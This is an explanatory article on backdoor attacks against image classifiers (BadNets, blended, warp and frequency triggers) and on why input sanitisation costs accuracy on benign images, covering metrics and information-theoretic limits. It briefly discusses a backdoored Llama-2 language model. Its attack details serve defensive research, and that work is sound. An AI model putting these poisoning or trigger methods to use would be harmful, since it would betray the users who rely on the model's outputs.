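# Why sanitising inputs against backdoors lowers accuracy on benign data

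## What are backdoor attacks and input sanitisation?

A backdoor attack tampers with a machine-learning model's training so that the model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Input sanitisation defends against this by altering every input before the model processes it, for instance by blurring an image or by shrinking and re-enlarging it, to try to destroy any trigger. The defender rarely knows what the trigger looks like or which inputs contain it, so the defence also alters harmless inputs, and the model usually classifies fewer of these correctly than it would have otherwise.

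Most research on the problem concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign each image to one of a fixed set of classes. Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its answers match the labels of the images in a training set as closely as possible. Anyone who can change some of those images and labels can therefore change what the network learns.

### Poisoning the training data

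*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave the standard example of a backdoor attack. A user wants a network that recognises US traffic signs but lacks the computing power to train one, and so hands the job to an outside trainer, who is dishonest. The trainer copies some of the training images and pastes a trigger, a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, onto the sign in each copy. He relabels the altered stop signs as "speed limit", adds the copies to the training set, and trains the network without changing the architecture the user specified. To fit this data, the network has to learn both the ordinary appearance of the signs and the exception for yellow squares. In one of the paper's backdoored sign networks, groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was present.

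The user tests the finished network on images that the trainer has never had. None of these images contains a yellow square, so the test doesn't expose the backdoor. Average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for an honestly trained network. Accuracy on speed-limit signs fell further, from 88.3% to 82.9%, but a user without an honestly trained network for comparison could not notice this. Once the network is in use, anyone with a yellow sticker can make it misread a stop sign. In the tests, it labelled 90.3% of the stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

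Let f be the classifier, x a benign image with true label y, B(x) the same image with the trigger added, and t the attacker's target label. The attacker wants f(x) = y and f(B(x)) = t for every x. The attack success rate is the share of triggered images that f labels as t.

An attacker can plant a backdoor without running the training. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes an insider who can only add a few images to someone else's dataset and knows neither the network nor the rest of the data. For a face-recognition system with about 600,000 training images, 115 poisoned images were enough to make a faint overlay work as a trigger more than 80% of the time.

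Experiments have clearly demonstrated the backdoor attacks that sanitisation addresses, but there is little documentation of them in practice. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, judges poisoning attacks difficult to mount in the real world because they require control over training. The incidents it lists involve a Microsoft chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and a malware-detection service, all of which kept learning from what users sent them. None involved a hidden trigger in an image classifier.

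### Types of trigger

The simplest trigger is a patch, a small block of pixels in a fixed place. Researchers testing defences usually call this attack "BadNets", after the paper of that name, but the patch's size varies between studies, so two results "against BadNets" can concern rather different attacks. *SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) uses a 2 × 2 pixel block on 32 × 32 images, which covers 0.4% of the picture. *Lite-BD* (Miah and Bi, 2026) uses 6 × 6 pixels, nine times the area.

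A backdoor that relies on a fixed patch can fail if the patch moves slightly. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) trained networks to respond to a 3 × 3 square in one corner, then moved the square by two or three pixels at test time. The attack success rate fell from 100% to below 50%. This makes simple sanitisation plausible, since flipping or shrinking an image also moves the patch. But the paper also showed that an attacker can overcome this weakness by randomly flipping and shrinking the poisoned images during training, so that the network learns to recognise the patch wherever it appears. The strengthened attack survived the transformations that had stopped the original, and it also worked on printed images photographed with a camera. It is known in later tests as PhysicalBA. The version in the software toolbox *BackdoorBox* (2023) varies the brightness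 and contrast of the poisoned images by up to 20%, rotates them by up to 10 degrees, shifts them by up to a tenth of their width or height and shrinks them to between 80% and 90% of their size.

The Blended attack, which comes from the 2017 paper by Chen and colleagues, spreads the trigger over the whole picture. The attacker lays a second image k, such as a Hello Kitty cartoon or a field of random noise, faintly over the original x:

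B(x) = α·k + (1 − α)·x

The blend ratio α controls how visible the overlay is. Yu and colleagues use 0.2 for noise and 0.1 for cartoons. They list the cartoon version separately as "Semantic Blended" because a recognisable picture behaves differently from noise when a defence tries to restore the image.

A warp can serve as a trigger without adding anything to the image. In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) choose small random displacements at a coarse grid of points, 4 × 4 in their experiments, and interpolate between them so that the whole picture bends slightly and smoothly. During training, they also show the network images with other random warps and the correct labels, which teaches it to respond only to one specific warp. Testers asked to tell altered images from clean ones were wrong 28% of the time for warped images and less than 8% of the time for each of four older kinds of trigger.

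A frequency-domain trigger changes some of the wave patterns that make up an image. The mathematical transform used in JPEG compression rewrites an image as a sum of these patterns. Low frequencies carry the broad areas of light and colour, and high frequencies carry edges, fine texture and noise. Natural images hold most of their energy in the low frequencies, as *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021) notes, and people hardly notice small changes in the others. In *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021) divide the image into blocks of 32 × 32 pixels and strengthen one middle and one high frequency in the colour channels of each block. They use both because a high-frequency trigger is nearly invisible but a smoothing filter can erase it, while a middle-frequency one is harder to filter out. The change causes a tiny disturbance in pixels scattered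 across the picture. The attack succeeded 98.78% of the time on average and lowered accuracy on benign images by 0.56%.

For a defender, the main distinction is whether a trigger occupies one spot or spreads across the whole image. A patch leaves the rest of the image intact, so a defence that finds it can cut it out and fill the hole. Overlays, warps and frequency changes have no single region to cut out, and Yu and colleagues point out that defences that mask suspicious regions struggle with such distributed patterns.

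### The defender's position

The defender in this literature typically uses a model that someone else trained. *REFINE* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes a defender who buys or downloads a trained network, lacks the resources to alter it, and needs a correct answer for every input. Miah and Bi assume black-box access, meaning that the model runs on a provider's servers and the defender can only submit inputs and observe the predictions. Yu and colleagues further assume that the defender has no training data, no clean examples from the task, and no information on whether a particular input carries a trigger.

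These differences affect which methods are available. The REFINE defender has unlabelled images of the same kind as the training data and uses them to fit the defence to the model. Yu and colleagues excluded such methods from their comparison because a strict black-box defender has no such images. None of the defenders knows the trigger's shape, its position or the label it produces, and they may have no proof that the model contains a backdoor.

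### Four kinds of defence

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys defences, which intervene at different points between the training data and the final answer.

Whoever trains the model can clean the training set. Poisoned images often produce distinctive activity inside the network, so the trainer groups each class's images by that activity and removes a small cluster that stands apart. According to NIST, this works better when a fairly large share of the data is poisoned than against stealthy attacks. Someone who receives only the finished model cannot use this method.

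Someone with access to the model's weights can try to remove the backdoor. One method prunes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, because some of them may serve only to detect the trigger. Another continues training the model on clean data until the trigger's effect fades. A customer of an online service cannot use either method because they do not have the weights.

Another defence leaves the model unchanged and rejects suspicious inputs. STRIP, a well-known test, mixes each incoming image with various perturbations and compares the model's predictions. The predictions vary for an ordinary image, but a trigger tends to produce the same one every time. A rejected input gets no classification, which is a problem for a car that still needs to recognise a stop sign with a sticker on it. A detector will also sometimes reject unusual but harmless images.

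Input sanitisation avoids that drawback by changing the image and classifying the result. If the change destroys the trigger and spares the sign, the model gives the right answer even for an attacked image. (The vocabulary can mislead here. NIST uses "training data sanitization" for cleaning the training set, and most papers on altering inputs call it purification.)

Li and colleagues argue that sanitising inputs is practical because the defender only has to transform the image, the same transformation can work against different attacks, and the method needs neither extra data nor any change to the model. They conclude that it would be the "primary choice" for people who rely on third-party services. Simple transformations need little computation, but defences that use large generative models to restore the image afterwards can need much more. On one graphics processor, Yu and colleagues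 measured about 5 milliseconds per image for shrinking and padding and more than 15 seconds for the slowest restoration method.

Sanitising inputs lowers accuracy on benign images because the defender does not know what the trigger is. A defender who knew could remove the trigger and leave the rest of the image unchanged. Li and colleagues note that the user lacks this information and so cannot manipulate the trigger exactly. They therefore apply a transformation T to the whole image x and have the model classify T(x) instead. The defender also does not know which images an attacker has altered, so T has to be applied to all of them, including the great majority that in ordinary use carry no trigger. According to the *REFINE* paper by Chen and colleagues, a defence without information about the backdoor has to modify all of an image's features (the properties a classifier relies on) indiscriminately,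 including those that identify the object.

Some defences use a detector to find suspicious images, or suspicious parts of an image, and alter only those. This reduces the loss of accuracy on benign data, but any trigger that the detector misses reaches the model unchanged.

### The datasets

Tests of sanitisation mostly use the following public image datasets. The resolutions listed are those commonly used in the tests, and for several datasets they differ from the size of the original photographs.

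| Dataset | Content | Classes | Resolution in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | General objects, such as cars, ships and birds | 10 | 32 × 32 |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 43 | 32 × 32 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Items of clothing, in greyscale | 10 | 28 × 28 |
| Imagenette | Ten easily distinguished classes from ImageNet | 10 | 256 × 256 |
| ImageNet subsets | Selections from the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes | Varies by paper | Usually 224 × 224 |
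| Caltech101 | Objects of many kinds | 101 | Varies; original photographs about 300 × 200 |
| OxfordPets | Breeds of cat and dog | 37 | Varies |

Yu and colleagues use Caltech101 and OxfordPets to test an attack on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. These results therefore involve a different type of model, as well as different images, from the CIFAR-10 and GTSRB results. Papers that use an ImageNet subset choose their own classes, so accuracy figures from two such subsets are not directly comparable.

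## How is the accuracy cost measured?

The accuracy cost of a sanitiser is the classifier's accuracy on benign images minus its accuracy on the same images after sanitising. Researchers usually report the accuracy after sanitising together with two rates for triggered images. Let f be the classifier and P the sanitiser, so that f(P(x)) is the label a user gets for the image x. As before, y is the true label, B(x) is the image with the trigger added, and t is the attacker's target label.

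| Quantity | Share of test images for which | Usual names |
|---|---|---|
| Base accuracy | f(x) = y | Base CA, or clean accuracy with no defence |
| Sanitised-data accuracy | f(P(x)) = y | Clean accuracy (CA), benign accuracy (BA) |
| Attack success rate | f(P(B(x))) = t | ASR |
| Poisoned-sample accuracy | f(P(B(x))) = y | PA, robust accuracy |

Written out for a test set of n benign images, sanitised-data accuracy is

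(1/n) · Σ 1[f(P(xᵢ)) = yᵢ]

where the square bracket counts as 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. The other rates have the same form. Leaving P out of the last two gives the ASR and PA of the undefended model.

Accuracy with and without the defence has to be measured on the same model, because base accuracy varies from one backdoored network to another. In Yu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, their own defence, SemPurify, lowered accuracy on benign images from 94.59% to 90.80% with the PhysicalBA network, a drop of 3.79 points, and from 88.41% to 86.66% with the BadNets network, a drop of 1.75 points. The PhysicalBA network lost more accuracy even though its final accuracy was higher.

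Sanitising can even raise accuracy on benign data. When Miah and Bi sanitised benign images for a CIFAR-10 network with a backdoor triggered by a faint wave pattern, the network's accuracy on those images rose from 86.6% to 88.8%. Possibly the network had misclassified some benign images because they resembled triggered ones, and sanitising removed the resemblance.

Papers report changes in accuracy either in percentage points or as relative percentages. A fall from 94% to 87% is 7 percentage points, or 7.4% in relative terms, and it more than doubles the error rate, from 6% to 13%. Yu and colleagues describe a rise in PA from 69.17% to 82.84% as a 19.8% improvement, which is the relative figure; the difference is 13.67 points. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), whose defence *BDFirewall* removes different kinds of trigger in successive stages, use percent signs for differences in points.

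### Names for the same quantity

Work on input sanitisation usually calls accuracy on sanitised benign data "clean accuracy" (CA). No paper appears to use the phrase "sanitised data accuracy". Li, Zhu and colleagues give a formula for CA that applies the sanitiser before the model. Yu and colleagues define CA as the percentage of purified clean images that the poisoned model classifies correctly. Miah and Bi define it the same way and report "Base CA" in a separate column.

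Other backdoor papers use nearly identical names for base accuracy. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), "clean data accuracy" is accuracy on unmodified test images. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026), which concerns language models, uses CACC for a backdoored model's performance on clean inputs and treats it as a sign of how stealthy the attack is. A high CACC is good for the attacker and doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost to a defence. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, uses C-Acc for accuracy on clean samples and R-Acc ("robust accuracy") for what others call PA.

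Many papers don't report accuracy on benign data (clean accuracy). Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, examined 183 papers on backdoor defences of all kinds, published between 2018 and 2025. About 65% of those at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences reported attack success rate (ASR), but only 48% and 39%, respectively, reported clean accuracy. They list the lack of standard terminology and consistent reporting as an open problem.

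They also ask researchers to report accuracy with the defence applied to a model that has no backdoor. This is the figure that matters to users whose model turns out to have no backdoor, since they lose accuracy and gain nothing from the defence. Most of the papers they surveyed do not discuss this case. Yu and colleagues' main results table, for instance, has a row for networks without a backdoor, but it gives only base accuracy and leaves the entry for every defence blank.

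Researchers use other measures for models that don't assign a single label. An object detector draws boxes around several things in a picture and labels each one. Its score, mean average precision (mAP), reflects how well the boxes and labels match the true ones. *BadDet+* (2026) measures how much mAP falls when inputs are sanitised by JPEG compression. For a model that enlarges low-resolution pictures, Yu and colleagues measure how closely its output resembles the true high-resolution picture.

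### Sanitised inputs and sanitised training sets

"Accuracy after sanitisation" can also mean the accuracy of a model retrained on a cleaned training set. This is the share of unaltered test images x for which the new classifier g gives the correct label y, so that g(x) = y. Any loss comes from how cleaning changed the training data, for example by removing useful examples.

The loss in accuracy is often small. *SCR* (2026) removes the training images that its detector flags and trains a network from scratch on the rest. On each of three datasets, the average clean accuracy is within 0.4 points of that of a network trained on the original unpoisoned data. *SAGE* (2026), which cleans training data by comparing it with verified examples, reports a loss of 2.40 points for one attack on CIFAR-10 and at most 0.50 for three others. But the loss can be large. Another method in that comparison, FLARE,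 had the lowest attack success rate on those three attacks but left networks with accuracies between 46% and 55%.

None of these numbers measures how much sanitising inputs would lower accuracy. The retrained network classifies ordinary images at test time, whereas a network behind an input sanitiser has to classify altered images that it never trained on. The two kinds of measurement are easy to confuse because some methods can purify both training sets and test inputs. Zhou, Lv and colleagues (2023) designed DataElixir to purify poisoned training sets. Yu and colleagues applied it only to test images and did no retraining, so their accuracy figures for DataElixir measure the effect of sanitising inputs.

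### How a low ASR or a high accuracy can mislead

If a sanitiser replaces every image with a plain grey square, the classifier gives them all the same label, and the ASR is zero unless that label is the attacker's target. A sanitiser that does nothing has an accuracy cost of zero, because its sanitised-data accuracy equals base accuracy, but the backdoor works exactly as before.

ShrinkPad shrinks an image and pads it back to its original size. In Miah and Bi's tests on German traffic signs, it cut the attack success rate of the wave-pattern attack from 68% to 0%. But the network then classified only 8.6% of benign signs and 3.8% of triggered signs correctly, while random guessing among the 43 classes would give 2.3%. The transformation had made nearly all the signs unrecognisable to that network, with or without a trigger.

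Text models have a similar problem. The LessWrong post *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* (2026) re-examined attempts to remove a backdoor from the inside of a language model. The backdoor made the model answer any triggered request with one fixed sentence of refusal. By the usual count, the best intervention on Llama-2-7B-Chat reduced attack success by 95%. But many of the supposedly cured answers were refusals in slightly different words, which the count missed. The post proposes a behavioural ASR instead:

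1 − (share of good answers after removal) / (share of good answers expected from a model without the trigger)

On this measure the reduction was 46%. The corresponding quantity for an image classifier would be 1 minus PA divided by base accuracy.

Selective sanitisation produces the opposite error. Most benign images pass through unaltered, so sanitised-data accuracy stays high even when the alteration is destructive. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of benign images and the alteration lowers accuracy on those by 20 points, overall accuracy falls by one point. Yu and colleagues tested DataElixir, which sanitises selectively, on Imagenette with an overlay as the trigger. They measured 86.22% accuracy on benign images, against 86.19% with no defence, but the attack success rate was 96.66% because the detector had missed almost all the triggered images.

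One way to estimate how much accuracy a selective defence loses on false alarms is to bypass its detector and sanitise clean inputs directly. *SpeechGuard* (2026), a defence for speech recognition, normally sends only suspicious recordings through an autoencoder, a network that compresses a recording and then rebuilds it. When the researchers put 1,000 clean recordings straight through the autoencoder, accuracy fell by no more than 10%, except where the trigger was random noise. The loss on real false alarms may be larger, since clean recordings that a detector flags are probably more unusual than average.

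Reporting accuracy on sanitised data together with the attack success rate (ASR) reveals defences that do well on one measure but badly on the other. Abad and colleagues tested defences that act on training data and models. Some preserved accuracy but left the backdoor working, while others suppressed a difficult attack on a 100-class dataset only by reducing accuracy to below 10%.

### What poisoned-sample accuracy adds

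When a triggered image's true label is not the target, the classifier can give it the attacker's label, the true label, or some other wrong label. ASR counts the images given the attacker's label, and PA counts those given the true label. A defence can therefore lower ASR by moving images from the attacker's label to another wrong label, but this does not raise PA. When Yu and colleagues applied ShrinkPad to CIFAR-10 images with a noise overlay, ASR was 0.56% but PA was only 36.85%, because more than 60% of the images had gone from one wrong label to another.

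PA also helps show how much a selective defence damages the images it alters, because triggered images are the ones it is supposed to alter. On traffic signs with a patch trigger, DataElixir had a sanitised-data accuracy of 94.38% and an ASR of 2.49%, but its PA was 41.73%. The patch covers only four pixels and hides almost none of the sign, so the gap of more than 50 points between the two accuracies must come mainly from the defence's changes to the images.

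The inference is weaker for triggers that cover the whole image, because they damage it before any defence is applied. Li, Zhu and colleagues report a PA of 74.69% for overlays on CIFAR-10, compared with 88.52% on benign images. They attribute such gaps partly to the trigger interfering with the image and partly to imperfect reconstruction.

Sanitised-data accuracy is still needed when PA is high, because PA measures performance during an attack, and most users are not under attack most of the time.

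Papers also calculate ASR and PA over different sets of images. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) excludes images that already belong to the target class, because the target label is correct for them. *SAGE* does the same, which leaves 9,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. *DHBE* (2023) goes further and counts only images that the model classified correctly before the trigger was added, so that ordinary mistakes do not affect the rate.

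If the ASR and PA cover the same images and exclude the target class, they cannot add up to more than 100%, so a higher total is a sign of a mismatch. Yu and colleagues list an ASR of 100% and a PA of 10% for the undefended BadNets network on CIFAR-10. The PA apparently includes the tenth of the test set that belongs to the target class, which the network labels correctly because the trigger makes it predict that class. Including those images can add ten points to a PA near zero, but it makes little difference to a PA of 85%. In Miah and Bi's results for traffic signs, one defence has a PA of 92.8% and an ASR of 14.1% against the warping attack. Part of that ASR probably comes from correctly labelled signs of the target class. If so, even a perfect defence could not reduce it to zero.

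### Image-similarity scores

Some papers also report how much a sanitised image resembles the original. Three scores are common:

- PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) compares the images pixel by pixel. It equals 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE) for pixel values from 0 to 255, where MSE is the average squared difference. A PSNR of 28 decibels corresponds to a typical error of about 10 brightness levels. Higher is better.
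- SSIM (structural similarity) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small neighbourhoods. Identical images score 1.
- LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) runs both images through a trained neural network and compares the activity inside it. Identical images score 0, and lower is better.

Image-similarity scores such as PSNR are useful if people will view the sanitised image or another program will process it. They are a poor substitute for accuracy because they weight visible changes equally, whether or not the label depends on them. Shifting an image a few pixels to the side misaligns every edge and sharply lowers PSNR, but the object remains recognisable. In Yu and colleagues' measurements, ShrinkPad averages a PSNR of about 8 decibels, far below every other defence they tested on ordinary images. Yet when they used it in front of CLIP on Caltech101, accuracy fell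 only from 92.0% to 91.7%. Conversely, a tiny change that barely affects PSNR can cause a misclassification if it erases the one marking that separates two breeds of dog.

A high similarity score may also mean that the trigger is still there. BDMAE, a defence that looks for a suspicious region and redraws it, had the best scores in most of Yu and colleagues' comparisons. Its SSIM was 0.99 for images with the warp trigger, but that attack still succeeded 57% of the time on CIFAR-10. Yu and colleagues explain that when the defence fails to locate the trigger, the output stays close to the triggered input.

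### When is the cost worth paying?

Several papers combine accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) by fixing an acceptable loss of accuracy in advance. *Pick your Poison* (2023) scores a defence by the lowest ASR it can reach within that limit, and in one example stops the defence if a model with 95% accuracy drops below 93%. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* allows a loss of 5%. A limit makes comparisons between defences fair, but the limit itself is arbitrary. Whether a loss is worth accepting depends on how often attacks occur and how much harm they do.

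Suppose a classifier has a base accuracy of 94%, a sanitised-data accuracy of 87% and a PA of 85%, and that without the defence it gets every triggered image wrong. (The numbers are illustrative, though real defences produce similar ones.) Let q be the share of inputs that carry a trigger. Average accuracy is then

- without the defence: 94% · (1 − q)
- with the defence: 87% · (1 − q) + 85% · q

The defence improves average accuracy only if 85q is greater than 7(1 − q), so q, the share of inputs that are attacks, must exceed 7/92, or about 7.6%. Few systems face anywhere near that many attacks, so the defence usually lowers average accuracy.

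Suppose that 0.1% of images carry triggers, and that the defence lowers the attack success rate from 100% to 2% and accuracy on benign images by 7 percentage points. Out of 100,000 images, 100 are triggered and 99,900 are benign. The defence prevents 98 attacks and causes 6,993 additional errors on benign images. It is worthwhile only if a successful attack does more than about 71 times as much harm as an error on a benign image.

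That ratio could be reasonable where an attacker picks the moment and the victim, as with a face-recognition lock on a secure building. It is less obviously reasonable for traffic signs, because a car that misreads a stop sign blurred by the sanitiser is as dangerous as one that misreads a stop sign with an attacker's sticker on it, and the blurring would cause many more misreadings.

The required ratio is far more sensitive to the accuracy loss than to the last few points of ASR. If the defence left an ASR of 10% instead of 2%, the ratio would rise only from 71 to 78, whereas halving the accuracy loss to 3.5 points would lower it to 36. The probability that the model has a backdoor matters even more. These figures are for a model that certainly has one. If the probability is one in a hundred, and the sanitiser lowers a clean model's accuracy as much as a backdoored one's, the ratio becomes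 roughly 7,100.

### Sampling error

All these rates are estimates from a finite number of test images. For an accuracy p measured on n randomly chosen images, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

An accuracy of 88% measured on 100 images has a standard error of about 3.2 points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 82% to 94%. The standard error falls to about 0.3 points on the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images.

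Small samples limit some published comparisons. Miah and Bi tested ten transformations on 100 random CIFAR-10 images and triggered copies of them, then chose shrinking an image and enlarging it again as the basic operation of their defence. A sample of that size can show that one transformation stops an attack and another doesn't, but it can't reliably rank transformations whose accuracy losses differ by two or three percentage points.

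Testing the same images before and after sanitisation makes the estimated drop in accuracy more precise, because only images whose result changes affect it. Suppose that out of 100 images, the sanitiser turns nine correct answers into wrong ones and two wrong answers into correct ones. The estimated drop is 7 percentage points with a standard error of 3.2, compared with about 4.1 if the two accuracies had come from separate samples. The 95% confidence interval still runs from under 1 point to more than 13.

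Few papers report such ranges, but *Antares-Smaug* (2026), which tests text sanitisers, gives them for the paired change in accuracy on 566 clean items. With one defence, a model's accuracy fell by 2.1 points, with a 95% range from a loss of 4.4 to a gain of 0.4, so the fall may be due to chance. Another sanitiser had a change of exactly zero and a range of zero width. The researchers computed the ranges by repeatedly resampling the observed items, which always gives zero when no item's result changed. A harmful change too rare to appear in 566 items could still affect about one input in 200.

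## Why does removing an unknown trigger remove useful information?

Sanitising an image can cause a wrong label in two ways. One is information loss, in which sanitising destroys the evidence of what the object was, so no classifier could label the result reliably. The other is distribution shift, in which the evidence survives in a form that was absent from the network's training data. Accuracy on sanitised data counts both kinds of error together. Retraining the classifier or restoring the image can undo a distribution shift, but nothing done to the sanitised image can recover lost information.

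### Information loss

A heavy blur can turn a 30 km/h sign and an 80 km/h sign into nearly the same picture. Once two different images have become identical, no later step can tell which was which. Information theory expresses this as the data-processing inequality:

I(Y; T(X)) ≤ I(Y; X)

X is the image, Y its true label and T the sanitiser. The mutual information, I(Y; X), measures how much seeing the image reduces uncertainty about the label. One bit is enough to identify which of two equally likely labels is correct, and 3.32 bits are enough for ten. According to the inequality, a sanitised image never carries more information about the label than the original. This holds for any T, including random noise and large generative models, as long as the image is T's only source of information about its label.

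Fano's inequality turns a shortage of information into a minimum error rate. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, state it for a guess Ŷ among K possible labels:

H(Y | Ŷ) ≤ H₂(Pe) + Pe · log₂(K − 1)

Pe is the probability that the guess Ŷ is wrong, and H(Y | Ŷ) is the uncertainty about the label Y that remains once the guess is known. One can resolve that uncertainty by first asking whether the guess is right. The answer carries H₂(Pe) bits of information, where H₂(Pe) = −Pe·log₂Pe − (1 − Pe)·log₂(1 − Pe). If the guess is wrong, the label is one of the K − 1 others, and identifying it takes at most log₂(K − 1) more bits.

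The guess depends only on the sanitised image, so it can't reduce the uncertainty about the class by more than I(Y; T(X)). As an invented example, suppose that sanitised images from ten equally common classes carry 2 of the 3.32 bits needed to identify the class. At least 1.32 bits of uncertainty remain, so by Fano's inequality the error rate must be at least about 19% for any classifier. Calculating the mutual information between real photographs and their labels would require their full probability distribution, which nobody has, so Fano's bound explains why a limit exists but can't predict the accuracy of a real defence.

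Sanitising can also remove information about the label without lowering accuracy. *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (Liu, Zhang and Xiong, 2019) proves for two classes that processing an image never lowers the best achievable error rate. The rate stays the same exactly when no output can come both from an image that more probably belongs to one class and from an image that more probably belongs to the other. A sanitiser can therefore map any number of images to the same output without raising this rate, provided that the best classifier would have given them all the same label.

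These results limit the accuracy of the best possible classifier, which real networks don't reach. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, show that processing can therefore still help real networks. In a simplified two-class problem with equally many training examples per class, they prove that for any finite number of examples, some processing lowers the error rate if the classifier is also trained on processed data. They also trained networks on noisy CIFAR-10 images, with and without denoising them first. Denoising reduced errors, although a denoised image contains no more information about its label than the noisy one. The benefit shrank towards zero when training data were very scarce or very plentiful.

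### Distribution shift

A photographic negative contains all the information in the original, since inverting it again recovers the picture exactly. But a network trained only on ordinary photographs would probably still give wrong answers for many negatives, because nothing in its training guarantees that it can handle images that look different.

Many alterations make an image unfamiliar and destroy part of it at the same time. Haze is a simple example. Pei, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Image Degradations to CNN-based Image Classification*, add artificial haze to photographs by computing each pixel as

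I = t·J + (1 − t)·A

where J is the pixel's original brightness, A is the brightness of the surrounding light and t is the share of light from the scene that gets through. Anyone who knows t and A can solve for J, so thin haze mostly causes distribution shift. Thick haze also causes information loss, because image files usually store brightness in whole numbers. If t is 0.1, two pixels that were 5 levels apart end up half a level apart and often round to the same value.

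Training a network on altered images is one way to separate the effects of distribution shift from those of information loss, and *Learning degraded image classification with restoration data fidelity* (2021) reports such a test. Networks trained on clean images classified degraded images better if a restoration network repaired them first. Training on degraded images raised accuracy greatly, and repairing the images then lowered the accuracy of these retrained networks. The errors that retraining removed must have come from distribution shift, because the degraded images still contained the evidence needed to classify them correctly. But accuracy still fell as the degradation grew stronger, with or without retraining. The paper attributes this to information loss, which is plausible, although a retrained network may also fail to use all the evidence that remains.

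The user of a third-party model can't retrain it, so they suffer both kinds of error. Chen and colleagues looked for the effect inside a backdoored CIFAR-10 network by sanitising images with ShrinkPad and BDMAE at low and high strength and plotting the network's features for them. Stronger sanitisation moved the centre of the benign images' features further from its original position. Distribution shift would cause this movement, but information loss could too. The plots also can't show how large the movement was, because they use t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions without preserving distances faithfully.

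### A model with two classes

To quantify the difference, suppose that the only useful evidence in an image is a single number x. In each class, x follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, centred on +m in one class and −m in the other. The classes are equally common, and the classifier chooses between them by whether x is above or below zero. Its accuracy is Φ(m/s), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With m = 2 and s = 1, accuracy is Φ(2), or 97.7%.

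If a sanitiser adds random noise with variance 3, the total variance rises to 4, so s becomes 2 and accuracy falls to Φ(1), or 84.1%. The two curves still mirror each other around zero, so zero is still the best boundary and retraining the classifier would not improve accuracy.

Another sanitiser adds exactly 1 to every input. The class averages become 3 and −1, but the classifier still puts the boundary at zero. It classifies 99.9% of the upper class and 84.1% of the lower class correctly, or 92.0% overall. Moving the boundary to 1 restores accuracy to 97.7%, and so does subtracting 1 from every sanitised input.

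| Alteration | Accuracy with the boundary at 0 | Accuracy with the best boundary | Information about the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 97.7% | 0.91 bits |
| Noise of variance 3 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 0.49 bits |
| Shift of 1 | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.91 bits |
| Keep only the sign of x | 97.7% | 97.7% | 0.84 bits |

Keeping only the sign of x discards the difference between clear cases and borderline ones. That difference carries information about the label, but the classifier never used it, so accuracy doesn't change.

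For the noisy inputs, Fano's inequality gives a minimum error rate of about 11.5%, while the actual rate is 15.9%. This minimum can be well below the true error rate.

### What restoration can recover

Many defences follow the destructive step with a generative model that redraws the image. In the two-class model, a restorer that has learned what clean inputs look like can undo the shift of 1 but not the noise. Suppose it moves every noisy input to the nearer class average, +2 or −2. Every output now looks like a perfect example of some class, but accuracy is still 84.1%, because 15.9% of the inputs have moved to the wrong class's average.

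Diffusion models, which many defences use, can fail in the same way. They add random noise to an image and then remove it in steps, which moves the image towards pictures like those in their training data. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, illustrate "purification error" with points in two clusters, around +1 and −1. A point that starts in the upper cluster can end up in the lower one after noising and denoising. Their subject is adversarial examples, inputs with small changes calculated to fool an ordinary network with no backdoor, but the purification procedure is the same. They point out that an earlier theorem supporting these defences implies that with enough noise the output will resemble clean data, but not that it will belong to the same class as the input. Adding more noise makes the attacker's changes easier to remove but also removes more of the picture's overall content.

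A restorer trained on millions of photographs has the same limit. Its output still depends on the label only through the degraded image, as Turgeman and Tirer note for a pretrained denoiser, so the data-processing inequality applies. The restorer can learn the usual shape of a cat's ear from its training data, but not the shape of the particular ear that the sanitiser blurred.

*ODPure* (2026), a defence for object detectors, corrupts images and then reconstructs them. Corruption lowered the detector's score (mAP) from 78.3% to 42.8%, and reconstruction raised it to 51.5%, recovering 8.7 of the 35.5 points lost. Those 8.7 points must have been lost to distribution shift, since the corrupted images still contained the information needed to recover them. The other 26.8 points could have been lost to either distribution shift or missing information, because a better reconstruction, or a detector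 trained on corrupted images, might have recovered more.

Restoration can also create a distribution shift. Classifiers usually train on deliberately varied images, such as rotated or recoloured ones, while diffusion models mostly train on unvaried images so that their output looks natural. Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, argue that a diffusion model therefore pulls an unusual image towards its own training data, even if the classifier could have handled the image as it was. In their tests on clean ImageNet images, DiffPure, a widely used diffusion method, produced images much less similar to the originals (a PSNR of 25.5 decibels) than a purifier they trained to reproduce the clean image (34.8 decibels).

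### Why triggers and useful detail overlap

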